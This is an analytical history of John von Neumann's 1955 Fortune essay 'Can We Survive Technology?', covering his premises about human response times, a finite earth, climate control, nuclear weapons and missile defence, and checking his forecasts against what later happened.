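# Von Neumann's argument that technology would outpace society's capacity to respond, and its later history

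## Von Neumann in 1955 and the texts that carry the argument

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born American mathematician who helped found game theory and electronic computing and worked on the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. In 1955, while a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, he argued that dangerous technology was beginning to outpace people's ability to respond to it. He made the argument most fully in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for the June 1955 issue of the business magazine Fortune.

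Von Neumann argued that technology, including weapons technology, was accelerating, while the time people needed to notice a new danger, understand it and develop a response depended largely on human reaction times and habits, which hardly change. A new weapon could therefore decide a war before anyone had developed a defense against it.

This three-sentence version of the argument is a reconstruction. Each sentence has a basis in von Neumann's own words, but the three come from separate paragraphs of the essay, and he used the second mainly to explain why political and economic units had kept growing in size.

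### The offices behind the argument

Von Neumann grew up in Budapest as the eldest son of a banker. He took a diploma in chemical engineering at Zurich and a doctorate in mathematics at Budapest at about the same time, and in 1933 he became the youngest permanent faculty member at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), who was his friend for twenty-five years and worked with him on nuclear weapons, describes what came next. Late in 1943 von Neumann began consulting at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller were the first there to see the advantages of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of fissile metal until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. According to Ulam, von Neumann turned to electronic computers because even crude versions of the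 equations for an implosion had no explicit solution, and working them through by hand or on desk calculators would have taken far too long.

The ENIAC, an early Army-funded electronic computer, needed new wiring for every problem. In 1944 and 1945 von Neumann worked out how a machine with one fixed set of circuits could solve many different problems by following coded instructions. Ulam credits him with this idea, but J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who built the ENIAC, also claimed it. Von Neumann then supervised the construction of a computer at Princeton, and he was setting up calculations for Los Alamos before the engineers had finished it. One of these took more than a billion elementary steps to determine whether a thermonuclear reaction, once started, would propagate. Von Neumann had thus seen one new technology speed the development of another, and Fortune's editors, in the note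 they printed with his essay (1955), credited his computer with a key role in building the hydrogen bomb.

Bochner (1958), in *John von Neumann*, the memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes him in his closing years as "busily filling many positions". In one of them, from 1954, he chaired the government's advisory committee on guided missiles, which Ulam also calls the ICBM Committee, after the intercontinental ballistic missile. The prospect of a lighter thermonuclear warhead changed the value of several weapons at once. According to Time's *Missiles Away*, it made the intercontinental missile practical and missiles with a range of up to 1,500 miles enormously valuable. Antiaircraft missiles also became more urgent, because Soviet aircraft might carry similarly light bombs.

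The other post was on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran nuclear weapons production and reactor development in the United States. President Eisenhower named him to it in October 1954. Von Neumann took leave from Princeton and gave up all his other commitments except the missile chairmanship. His active service was short because in the summer of 1955 an X-ray revealed the first signs of the disease that killed him in February 1957. *A Complete Bibliography of Publications of John von Neumann* (Beebe, 2025) transcribes the New York Times headline on his death, which began with the Commission and the H-bomb and mentioned quantum theory only later.

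Von Neumann signed the Fortune essay as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. His knowledge of the secret weapons work of the time gives the essay weight, but his position also limited what he could print. This may be why he gave no examples when he wrote that minor nuclear inventions could decide a war.

The decade before the essay explains much of the alarm. Until 1945, defences could roughly keep up with bombers. Gains in speed and altitude helped the attacker, but radar, proximity-fused shells and other advances offset much of that advantage. The fission bomb upset the balance, because a single aircraft that got through could now destroy a city. The United States dropped two such bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In November 1952 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and in August 1953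 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion. The American monopoly on fission weapons had lasted four years, and the lead in fusion, on a generous reading of the Soviet test, nine months. Von Neumann was not the first to conclude that defence had fallen behind. *Science and National Strength*, a speech that Physics Today printed in 1953, had already complained that progress in defence had not matched the growth of atomic offence, and that the country had acquired a "terrific punch" together with a "glass jaw".

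### Four texts and what each is worth

In order of date, the texts are these.

- June 1955, "Can We Survive Technology?" This is first-hand, signed and complete. Fortune had asked public figures to imagine the next twenty-five years, in a series with the title "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Ellenberg (2025), in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, names Adlai Stevenson, Earl Warren and George Meany among the other contributors and remarks how far von Neumann's piece departed from the cheerful tone of the rest. A book of the series reprinted the essay, and so did the sixth volume of his *Collected Works*, which MacTutor's *John von Neumann books* dates to 1963. The sentence about countermeasures reads the same on Fortune's own website and in the *Collected Works*, so the wording is secure. As evidence of what he thought, nothing is better. As evidence that he was right it is thin: he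 offered almost no measurements of the pace of change and warned his readers that he would have to "engage in some speculation".

- 1955, "Defense in Atomic War". This is first-hand too, but only three pages long and confined to weapons. In it von Neumann reminisced about the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories and then turned to how quickly a defender must answer an attacker's tricks. It contains a figure for the growth of computing power, which the Fortune essay lacks. The piece is easy to miss. Ulam left it out of his bibliography of von Neumann's writings, while Beebe includes it.

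- December 1955, a talk on what recent developments in science meant for the economy and for economics, which Beebe enters under 1956. It belongs to the same months of von Neumann's life but to a neighbouring subject. All the parts of the argument about countermeasures already stand in the June essay, so nothing hangs on the talk.

- 1958, Ulam's memorial article. This is second-hand. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. He did not say when it took place, who took part or who chose the phrase. He also printed the sentence without quotation marks, although he had put them around another remark of von Neumann's immediately before it. The safest reading is that he was paraphrasing.

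Ulam is a better witness to von Neumann's record as a forecaster. He said that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about the military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After 1945 von Neumann wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely and would come almost at once. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical events, possibly under the influence of game theory. The Fortune essay dates from this less successful period, but its forecast is more guarded. In it, von Neumann called it presumptuous to say firmly whether war would come before 1980.

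### Countermeasure, response time, interval and doubling time

Von Neumann used the word "countermeasure" without defining it, and stating his argument exactly requires three more terms. A bicycle lock can serve as an example for all four.

Suppose a thief discovers that a ballpoint pen opens the most common bicycle lock in town. A *countermeasure* is anything devised to cancel or limit that specific danger, such as a redesigned lock, a guard at the station, or a rule that shops must take back the old model. The *response time* is the time from the appearance of the danger to a working countermeasure, say six months from the first theft until the redesigned lock is on the bicycles. The *interval between inventions* is the average time between one new danger that needs a countermeasure and the next, and in this example it starts at 24 months. The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity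 takes to double. If the number of new dangers per year doubles every four years, the interval halves every four years, while the response time stays at six months.

| Year | Interval between tricks (months) | Response time (months) | Tricks without an answer at any moment (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |

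The last column is roughly the response time divided by the interval, assuming the locksmiths can work on several tricks at once. If they must finish one before starting the next, the backlog keeps growing from year 8 onwards.

In general, if the interval starts at *I*, the response time is *R* and the doubling time is *D*, the interval shrinks to the response time after *D* × log₂(*I*/*R*). With the numbers above, that is 4 × log₂(24/6), or eight years. If the locksmiths cut their response time from six months to three, the two meet in year 12 instead of year 8. Each halving of the response time delays the meeting by one doubling time, so to stay ahead for good the locksmiths would have to halve it again every four years. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether human response times really are fixed.

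Von Neumann, however, feared that nuclear inventions "can be decisive in less time than would be required to devise specific countermeasures", and that comparison doesn't depend on the interval between inventions. One new trick is enough if a bicycle thief can use it to empty every rack in town before the town has a countermeasure. Acceleration makes such occasions more frequent, but whether any one of them is fatal depends on how much damage is possible before the response arrives. A town could live for years with four unanswered tricks if thieves used each to take only a few bicycles a month.

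### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers who cite von Neumann tend to conflate three claims: that change speeds up, that society cannot keep pace, and that the future becomes unpredictable. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim that change is accelerating is about technology alone. One can test it by measuring over time whether some quantity is growing and whether its doubling time is steady or shrinking, without studying governments or laws. Von Neumann asserted it flatly: "Technological evolution is still accelerating."

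The claim that society cannot keep pace compares the speed of technological change with the speed of society's response, so it can be true even when technology is not accelerating. If a new lock-picking trick appears every three months, and locksmiths need six months to counter each one and handle them one at a time, they will fall behind. Even during rapid acceleration, society may keep pace if its responses speed up as well. Von Neumann saw "every reason to fear" that countermeasures to nuclear weapons would come too late. About society at large, he only asked whether the necessary adjustments would come fast enough, and the most hopeful answer he could find was that the human species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

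Technological change can be fast and still predictable. In "Defense in Atomic War" von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, and he observed that ten such years make a thousandfold increase. Growth like that is easy to forecast for as long as it lasts. But he thought nobody could work out in advance how new technology would affect political and social relations, and that most first guesses about this turn out wrong. He drew this lesson from experience with smaller technological changes than the ones he expected, so he cannot have thought that change is unpredictable only when its pace is unprecedented.

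Ulam's sentence about a singularity connects the first claim to a supposed break in human affairs. It contains nothing about response times or countermeasures, so quoting it doesn't show that von Neumann thought society was too slow.

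## The argument of "Can We Survive Technology?" step by step

The Fortune essay depends on a claim that the three-sentence version leaves out. Von Neumann held that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, people had coped with faster technology by spreading it over larger areas, and that by 1955 they had almost no room left to expand.

### The premises and where they stand

Von Neumann did not number his premises, and passages on reactors, vacuum tubes and ice sheets separate them from the conclusion, which comes near the end. The steps below put his argument in logical order.

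1. Under the heading "Dangers—present and coming" he says that the industrial revolution made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. Each gain strengthened the other two, and all three speeded up large operations in industry, trade, politics and migration.
2. In the same paragraph he says that human reaction times, habits and other traits of body and mind set most time scales.
3. He infers that people mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, instead of the same things in less time. Political, economic and cultural units grew accordingly.
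4. The second paragraph of the essay explains why this growth mattered. Room to expand, on the map and in politics, was a "safety factor" that took up the tensions new technology created.
5. The earth has a fixed size, and by 1955 the expansion had reached that limit or come close to it.
6. Technology is still accelerating, he writes at the start of "When reactors grow up". Under "The indifferent controls" he adds that the newest kinds can act from any point on the earth on any other, while institutions still rest on the old geography.
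7. Also under "The indifferent controls", he says that the techniques that create the danger are useful themselves or close relatives of useful ones, so the danger is "intrinsic".
8. The conclusion comes under "Survival—a possibility". Further acceleration "can no longer be absorbed as in the past" by extending the area of operations.

The argument depends most on its premise about human time scales, but von Neumann supports this premise the least. He introduces it with the words "The reason is clear" and offers no figures. His phrase "most time scales" also allows for exceptions, which turn out to matter a good deal.

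"Safety factor" is an engineer's term for the margin by which a structure is stronger than its expected load. Von Neumann's was unusual because it kept growing with the load. He did not spell out how expansion relieved tension, but a mill town that outgrew the farms around it could, for example, buy grain from farther away, and a larger state could abolish local tariffs that hindered a railway. He called this room "Lebensraum" (German for "living space"), a loaded word ten years after the war. The word is also a reminder that people already lived on much of the new land. Expansion was no safety factor for those whom the European powers colonised, and the essay does not consider the harm to them.

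### The same season in 1800 and in 1950

An example with invented numbers shows how greater speed leads to a larger area. Suppose a trading house buys grain between the harvest and the first snow, a season of 90 days. Its buyers spend 50 of those days inspecting grain, haggling and waiting for farmers to decide, which leaves 20 days to travel out and 20 to travel back. In 1800 they go by cart at 30 km a day and can reach farms up to 600 km away. In 1950 they average 300 km a day by train, ship and lorry, including stops, and can reach farms up to 6,000 km away. Haggling takes as long as before and winter comes at the same time, so the season still lasts 90 days, but the territory is more than ninety times as large.

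| Speed (km per day) | Farthest reach in 20 days (km) | Territory in reach, sea included (million km²) | Share of the earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 6,000 | 105 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 510 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 20,000 | 510 | 100% |

If *v* is the speed and *t* the travel time each way, the reach is *r* = *vt*. On a globe of radius *R* (about 6,371 km), the territory within reach is 2π*R*²(1 − cos(*r*/*R*)). For short distances this is close to π*r*², so doubling the speed quadruples the territory. A reach of about 20,000 km covers the whole globe, and more speed adds no territory. Buyers who travel 3,000 km a day reach the remotest farm in less than a week and return with about 27 days to spare, and the whole argument depends on what happens to those days.

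There is some evidence that people use faster transport to travel farther. Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, drew on field work by the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi, who found that people worldwide travel for about an hour a day on average. At walking pace, a one-hour round trip reaches 2.5 km from home. That is roughly the radius of the land around a Greek village, and it was the radius of Berlin in 1800. By the age of the car, Berlin's radius had grown to about 20 km, and in American cities a driver's territory was about 60 times a walker's.

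Marchetti applied the same reasoning to empires, which are closer to von Neumann's subject. The largest empires in Chinese Asia levelled off at about 0.7 million km² when officials and soldiers travelled on foot, and at about 10 million km² when they travelled on horseback. In both cases the edge lay about 15 days from the capital, and Marchetti thought that empires which grew beyond this split. His diameters imply believable speeds of about 31 km a day on foot and 123 km on horseback. But he attributed both the hour of daily travel and the 15-day limit to instinct, and he knew of no study of the limit on empires. Commuting is also much narrower than the industrial and political processes von Neumann had in mind. The figures make von Neumann's premise plausible for travel and for government at a distance, but they don't settle whether it holds for those other processes.

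The idea was older than the essay. According to Futility Closet's *Marchetti's Constant* (2025), Bertrand Russell had remarked that each improvement in locomotion enlarged the area over which people had to move, so a man who once walked half an hour to work still needed half an hour to get there. The historian Lewis Mumford was crediting Russell with the observation by 1934, according to Amusement Logic. Scholars also studied technology's effect on the size of states. Hornell Hart wrote a chapter on technology and the growth of political areas in a volume by Ogburn, Hart and colleagues.

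According to *The Fundamental Importance of Marchetti's Constant* (Goff, 2025), Mumford also thought that the typewriter and the telephone had brought no gain in efficiency, because people came to expect more messages of less value. Von Neumann left this effect out. People used the extra speed to send more messages, and the size of the earth doesn't obviously limit how many they can send. The grain buyers could likewise use their 27 days for a second round of purchases.

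On von Neumann's account, the crisis came from technology accelerating while the room for it to expand ran out. If speed alone were the trouble, every earlier acceleration should have brought a smaller version of the same crisis, and slowing down would have helped at any date. He thought the nineteenth century could accelerate safely because technology still had room to spread geographically. He traced some phases of the crisis back to 1914 but saw it plainly only in the 1940s, when that room was running out. A test of his argument therefore needs both growth rates and some measure of how far a technology's effects reach compared with the territory of whoever has to deal with them.

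### Nuclear energy, automation and climate control

The middle of the essay goes through three technologies, and each supports a different premise.

Von Neumann discusses nuclear energy first. He thought reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States, and might already be more than competitive in countries where fuel was more expensive. The technology was only about fifteen years old, and most of that time had been spent on making plutonium. Engineers had also connected reactors to boilers and steam turbines, much as the first carmakers built cars that looked like buggies. He expected them to find a better design, and he expected industry to move beyond fission, which is not how nature normally releases nuclear energy. He also expected industry to learn to transmute elements on a large scale, which he called alchemy.

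Von Neumann remarks that nuclear processes in nature occur in whole stars and probably cannot occur in anything smaller, whereas people have to fit them onto industrial sites on one small planet. This difference in size is important to his argument because it makes nuclear energy the most literal example of technology outgrowing its surroundings. Nuclear energy also shows how closely related useful and destructive techniques are, since a bomb is an extreme form of the technology used in a power station.

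His second case is automation, which he traced from the valve and speed governor on Watt's steam engine through telephone relays and vacuum tubes to semiconductors. By 1955 some machines had up to 10,000 tubes and perhaps more than 100,000 magnetic cores, and performed millions of actions a second with only a few errors a day or week. He expected such machines to take over much of industrial control and of logistical and economic planning. He argued that better control was really better communication inside an organisation or a machine, and that progress in communication was "explosive" while progress in transport was steady. The case supports the claim that operations keep growing, since an office with a computer can plan for more factories than one without.

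Automatic control, however, fits badly with von Neumann's claim that people set the time scales. Watt's governor corrects an engine's speed without waiting for an attendant to notice a change. Once a machine detects and corrects changes itself, human reaction time no longer limits that process. Von Neumann described the shift to automatic control in detail but did not draw this conclusion, although it bears on his most important premise.

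Climate control is his third case and the one he developed furthest. People cannot control sunlight, he wrote, but delicate influences determine how much of it the earth keeps. If the dust from Krakatau's 1883 eruption had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He wrote that a thin layer of coloured matter on an ice field, or in the air above it, could melt the ice and change the local climate, and that this would cost about as much as building a railway system.

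Von Neumann had worked towards climate control for a decade. According to *Climate Modification Schemes*, part of Spencer Weart's online history for the American Institute of Physics, he called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton at the end of 1945, and they agreed that people might be able to modify the weather deliberately. They thought this could matter in the next war, for instance if a drought ruined the Soviet harvest. In the essay, though, climate control is chiefly an example of peaceful technology with worldwide effects. A measure taken in the Arctic might govern the weather in temperate countries. He thought such schemes would bind each nation's affairs to those of all the others more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war. This is a strong example of technology's reach but has little to do with its speed, because a scheme that took thirty years to melt the Arctic ice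 could still set nations against each other.

### Why he called the danger intrinsic

Von Neumann wrote that technology provides means of control that people can apply to any purpose, and that "the more useful they could be, the more unstabilizing their effects can also be". He therefore denied that the trouble lay with a few bad inventions.

The reasoning behind that sentence seems to be that a technique is useful when it produces a large effect cheaply and reliably, preferably at a distance, and an attacker wants the same properties. To warm a region on purpose, engineers must know where a little dust makes the most difference, and whoever knows that also knows how to spoil a neighbour's harvest. Making the technique more effective for constructive use therefore makes it more effective for hostile use too. Von Neumann later used this to argue against banning particular technologies.

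Rainmaking is a small example in which nobody meant any harm. After the war, companies sold "cloud seeding", scattering particles such as silver iodide crystals in a cloud so that raindrops would form around them. According to Weart's history for the AIP, as soon as one community tried to bring itself rain, people downwind hired lawyers to argue that it had stolen theirs. They did so even though scientists were unsure whether the method worked.

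The claim that a technology's usefulness and danger go together is too general. It is hard to see how a more effective polio vaccine makes the world less stable. The link is tightest for techniques that move a lot of energy or act over a wide area, and von Neumann picked his examples from those. He also treated two kinds of harm as one. A bomb or a man-made drought harms people because somebody chooses to use it against them, while carbon dioxide from furnaces warms the world although nobody intends it. Calling technology "neutral" does not help much in the second case, since ordinary use does the damage. His conclusion that the danger is intrinsic holds in both cases, but for different reasons, and a treaty against hostile use would deal only with the first.

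### Does a finite earth leave less time to respond?

The premises about area do not directly show that people have less time to respond to a new danger. If human habits determine how long most operations take, and those operations already cover as much territory as they can, the premises show only that extra speed cannot extend them further. In the grain example, the buyers can come home early, make a second round or stay at home, and even with instant travel they still need 50 days for inspecting and haggling. If slow human steps delay attackers as much as defenders, they protect people as well as endangering them.

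The argument works only if the harmful operation involves few slow human steps and the response involves many. Von Neumann believed that weapons had reached this point, and wrote that offensive weapons now made nonsense of "all plausible defensive time scales". The claim may well be right, but it rests on his knowledge of weapons and does not follow from the size of the earth.

His military examples suggest a better connection. Distance gives a country under attack time to react. He wrote that in 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major reverse without collapsing. If an attacker moves at speed *v* and has to cross a distance *d*, the defender has *d*/*v* to react. As long as states could add depth as fast as attackers gained speed, that time stayed the same. But no two places on earth are more than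 about 20,000 km apart, and once *d* stops growing, each doubling of *v* halves the longest time a defender can have. An army on foot that covers 30 km a day needs a month to cross 900 km, while a bomber flying at 800 km an hour can reach any point on earth in 25 hours, if it can refuel.

Von Neumann remarked that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. The comparison is about a country's size relative to the reach of the weapons used against it.

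The finite size of the earth therefore shortens the time available only for dangers that have to travel some distance, not for a poison made and used in the same town or for slow damage to the atmosphere. It also doesn't change how long a response takes. Greater speed reduces the warning time for a particular attack, but developing a countermeasure to a new type of weapon takes months or years of work in laboratories and factories. Von Neumann's sentence about nuclear countermeasures concerns this longer period, so it needs a separate argument.

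### Could political integration restore the safety factor?

The safety factor was political as well as geographical. Geographical expansion has to stop once operations cover the globe, but political integration can continue until the whole world forms a single unit, which was far from the case in 1955. Von Neumann's opening sentence describes the world as both "undersized and underorganized", and people can in principle improve its organisation even though they can't enlarge it.

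Many writers before him had drawn that conclusion. *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, a history of British and American thinking between 1910 and 1950, describes a widely shared view that machines were connecting the world faster than political institutions could adapt, and that international organisation was the solution. In 1924 Philip Noel-Baker presented the Covenant of the League of Nations as well suited to a world in which steamships, railways and the telegraph had all but destroyed the barriers of time and space. Five years later the political scientist Pitman Potter expected world markets to unify completely within seventy years, and "something approaching a real world state" to emerge.

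Von Neumann accepted much of this diagnosis but did not share the confidence in the proposed solution. He agreed that the world would need new political forms, but he thought that an authority strong enough to police technology everywhere could exist only after nations had settled their disputes, so it could not be the means of settling them.

Von Neumann could also have replied, from his premise about habits, that integration is itself a human process and so may be slow however fast people can travel. Marchetti offers some support for this. He compared telephone traffic between Canadian cities, and between those cities and nearby ones in the United States, with the level expected from their populations and the distance between them. A language barrier or a political border cut the traffic to about a tenth. He noted that aeroplanes had made a world government possible, but he expected politics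 to take some time to catch up.

The number of states has risen since 1945, contrary to what von Neumann's account of growing political units would predict. Griffiths (2016), in *The State of Secession in International Politics*, describes a long trend towards fewer states before then, strongest between 1860 and 1914, which does fit that account. But between 1945 and the time Griffiths wrote, 131 new states appeared, a threefold increase in 70 years. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193 members (United Nations, *UN Member States on the Record*). Transport and communications kept getting faster throughout, so speed may make large political units possible, but it evidently does not produce them by itself.

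The number of independent states is a crude measure of political organisation, because states can agree on a specific danger without merging. They did so on weather warfare, one of von Neumann's own fears. In 1974 the American public learned how extensively the Defense Department had seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud. A series of resolutions followed, leading to a 1976 international convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. Agreement was easier because the cloud seeding had failed, so states gave up little by banning it.

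The premises therefore establish less than the essay's tone suggests. They rule out geographical expansion as a way to relieve the strain, but political integration still could, though slowly and perhaps too late. Even complete integration would restore only part of what had been lost, because a world government would remove the main reason for firing missiles but would not lengthen the time they take to cross an ocean.

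### His forecasts against the record

Fortune had asked for a view of 1980, so the essay contains claims about the future that one can now check.

| What von Neumann wrote in 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A few decades hence energy "may be free" | People still pay for it |
| Intervention in weather and climate will probably come within a few decades, on a vast scale | Governments tried, with no convincing results |
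| Science is rapidly nearing the point where it can predict the effects of such intervention | It still cannot do so reliably |
| Computers will handle industrial control, logistics and planning | They do |
| It would be presumptuous to say whether war will come before 1980 | The superpowers did not go to war |
| Carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit | Emissions and temperatures kept rising |

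Von Neumann's best-known error is his forecast of free energy. Morson and Schapiro (2015), in *The Fabulous Future?*, looked back at the whole Fortune series after sixty years and found it "almost comically off the mark". They count his energy forecast among the errors, but they quote him as saying that energy "would be free", where he had written "may be". He was less certain than their quotation suggests, but he still judged badly, since he based large expectations for transport on the same idea. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Will Be Wonderful in the Year 2000* (2012) describes a gloomier forecast from the same period, in which atomic energy fails and solar power takes its place.

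Von Neumann treated nuclear power as a problem of engineering and fuel prices. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1977), who helped invent a small reactor after the United States declassified the technology in 1955, encountered public opposition. When people at Columbia University announced that they would install one on campus, many New Yorkers protested, although experts had certified it as harmless. Von Neumann allowed for large-scale political upheaval but not for local opposition to a reactor.

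Von Neumann was right about the cost of intervening in weather and climate but wrong about the science. In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that a few flights a day, burning sulphur in the stratosphere, could counter global warming, and later calculations reaffirmed that such a scheme would be affordable. Von Neumann recognized that the real obstacle was predicting in detail what an intervention would do, but he expected scientists to overcome it soon. Two years after the essay, an authority quoted in the AIP history warned of a "time barrier" beyond which detailed forecasts might remain impossible, because disturbances too small to observe could grow into large weather systems within days.

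Von Neumann had a stake in weather modification. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) notes that he listed it among the possible results of his research when he applied for funds for the first computer forecasts in 1950. The article also describes a newer hope that people might one day use the atmosphere's sensitivity to small disturbances to steer it. The record so far is discouraging. The American government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification research by the early 1970s, but it cut the budget sharply between 1972 and 1975.

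Von Neumann's predictions about computers were better. He called progress in control and communication explosive and expected computers to spread into areas that had never used calculation. Morson and Schapiro are therefore a little harsh when they complain that nobody in the series, "not even von Neumann", anticipated the information revolution. But he imagined large machines serving large organisations, and the essay doesn't mention small ones used by ordinary people.

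The question of war is harder to score because he declined to answer it in print. He did write that the conditions of 1955 would "normally" have led to war, meaning in any recent century. In private he seems to have been less cautious, and the early calamity he feared after 1945 did not come. Ulam said that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history led him to see the future by a sort of "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. The method works for certain very regular functions, whose values in one small region determine their values elsewhere, but history has no such regularity. Still, one peaceful outcome is weak evidence about how great the risk was, because the entry in the table would be the same if the world had come close to war.

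Carbon dioxide differs from the other items because von Neumann described past warming and made no forecast about it. He cited the warming as evidence that the climate is sensitive enough for people to change it on purpose. He had little reason to predict more warming, since he expected nuclear energy to replace coal and oil. According to Weart's history, by the 1970s people were already changing the atmosphere with pollution "vastly beyond anything the most aggressive warrior had imagined". Of everything in the essay, this best fits his premise about worldwide effects and local institutions. But it unfolded over generations, so it doesn't support the idea that danger comes from things happening too quickly for people to react.

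## New weapons and the time needed to counter them

Von Neumann was surest of his argument when he applied it to nuclear weapons. In the Fortune essay, he feared that even "minor inventions and feints" could appear faster than specific countermeasures could be developed. A minor invention might be a lighter warhead or a new way of blinding a radar, and a feint draws the defender's effort to the wrong place.

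In 1955, von Neumann feared that a recent invention could decide a nuclear war in an afternoon. The possibility of such a quick defeat was not new. He recalled people remarking during the First World War that the admiral commanding the British battle fleet could lose the empire in one afternoon. But he thought the navies of that time were still fairly safe against technological surprises. Although the admiral could lose through bad luck or bad judgment, a year of enemy research was unlikely to make his fleet useless.

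### Knowing the answer and using it in time

"Defense in Atomic War", von Neumann's short article of the same year, concerns a different delay. In the sentence at its head, he supposes that the enemy has only fifty possible tricks and that we know how to counter every one. He says this is still not enough, because "we must be able to counter them almost at the very instant they occur".

The defender therefore needs a short reaction time as well as a short response time. Reaction time is the seconds or minutes from the start of an attack to the moment when the countermeasure takes effect. Suppose a radar crew knows that changing frequency defeats a certain kind of jamming. The crew still has to notice the jamming, recognise which kind it is and change the frequency before the bombers have passed. If the crew is too slow, the bombers may destroy the city even though engineers found the countermeasure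 years earlier.

More research shortens response time but does not help a crew that picks the wrong switch. Automatic equipment, like Watt's governor, can react almost instantly. In the same article, von Neumann described how computers had become indispensable in ballistics, from gunnery tables to missile guidance.

The number fifty matters as well as the speed. Suppose each of fifty countermeasures works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. If the enemy tries all fifty tricks, the chance that every countermeasure works is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To raise that chance to 99%, each countermeasure would need to work 99.98% of the time. This calculation is an illustration, not von Neumann's own. The result is alarming only if a single failure is a disaster, which was true of hydrogen bombs but not of most earlier weapons. Independence is also a strong assumption. If one power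 cut can disable twenty countermeasures together, days without any failure become more common, but the failures that do occur are much worse.

Response time depends heavily on when people start. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, one of the first essays on strategy after Hiroshima, described the American ships at Pearl Harbor as virtually naked against aircraft. Two years after the attack, the Navy's chief of ordnance estimated that the close-in antiaircraft defences of the older battleships had become at least 100 times as effective. Brodie blamed admirals who had spent years denying that aircraft were a grave menace to battleships, and who had not even fitted the best guns available. Much of the delay therefore came from disbelief, which people can overcome. The Navy could correct its mistake because it still had ships to put guns on, but a country that loses its cities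 on the first day of a war would not have that chance.

### A rough model of unanswered threats

The rule from the bicycle thieves also applies to weapons. The average number of unanswered threats equals the response time divided by the average interval between inventions, a relation queueing theorists call Little's law. Von Neumann never wrote down such a model, and the numbers below are invented to illustrate it. The last column gives the chance that at least one threat is unanswered at a given moment. For response time *R* and average interval *I*, this is 1 − e^(−*R*/*I*) if inventions come at random.

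| Response time (years) | Interval between inventions (years) | Unanswered threats (average) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5, with work begun 3 years early | 2 | 1 | 63% |

In the second row, inventions come five times as often as in the first but the response takes just as long, which leaves the defender dangerously exposed. In the third row, the time between inventions and the response time are both a fifth of those in the first, so the defender is exactly as exposed as in the first row.

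The last row allows for foresight, since defenders can sometimes start working on an answer before a weapon appears. In 1954, before anyone had built an intercontinental missile, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the United States Air Force, were asking how American bombers could survive an attack by such missiles. If a response takes five years, a three-year head start leaves two years of work after the weapon appears, and a long enough head start eliminates the exposure.

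Secrecy can delay the response to a new weapon, because the other side may not know that it has anything to counter. Von Neumann guessed that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps half a decade. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) gives an example involving P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist with wartime experience of military research. In a 1956 book, Blackett judged it fairly safe to disregard the possibility that some secret device had completely changed the military situation. A few pages later he called it unlikely that American scientists had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. They had found a way to do it, and Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, thought that this invalidated Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism. The smaller bomb is probably the closest recorded example of the kind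 of invention von Neumann had in mind.

The model assumes that all threats are equally bad, that each is eventually countered, and that the attacker does not respond to the countermeasure. The last two assumptions failed in defence against ballistic missiles, the most direct test of the argument.

### The test in missile defence

Two months after Hiroshima, Admiral Chester Nimitz told an audience in Washington that people had so far devised a counterweapon or defence against every weapon. President Truman said much the same to Congress later that month. But the defence against Germany's V-2 rocket, which had fallen on London the year before, had been practically useless, and after five centuries of firearms armies still had no adequate defence against bullets.

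Earlier air defences worked by wearing the attacker down. If a defender shoots down 10% of the bombers in each raid and the attacker needs twenty raids to wreck a city, only about 12% of the original force is left. With atomic bombs, the attacker may need only one raid, in which 90% of the bombers get through. Brodie therefore thought the bomb's essential novelty was that it concentrated violence in time. TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but slowly enough for the defender to wear down the attacker, learn from earlier raids and make repairs.

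Missiles shortened the time further. RAND's 1954 analysis, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, estimated that improved radars near the target would give two and a half to three minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, which "would barely permit even prayer". None of the active defences then known would have been enough. In 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is There a Defense Against the ICBM?* reached a similar figure without secret information. A radar with a range of about 300 miles would give roughly two minutes' warning of a warhead travelling at 10,000 miles an hour.

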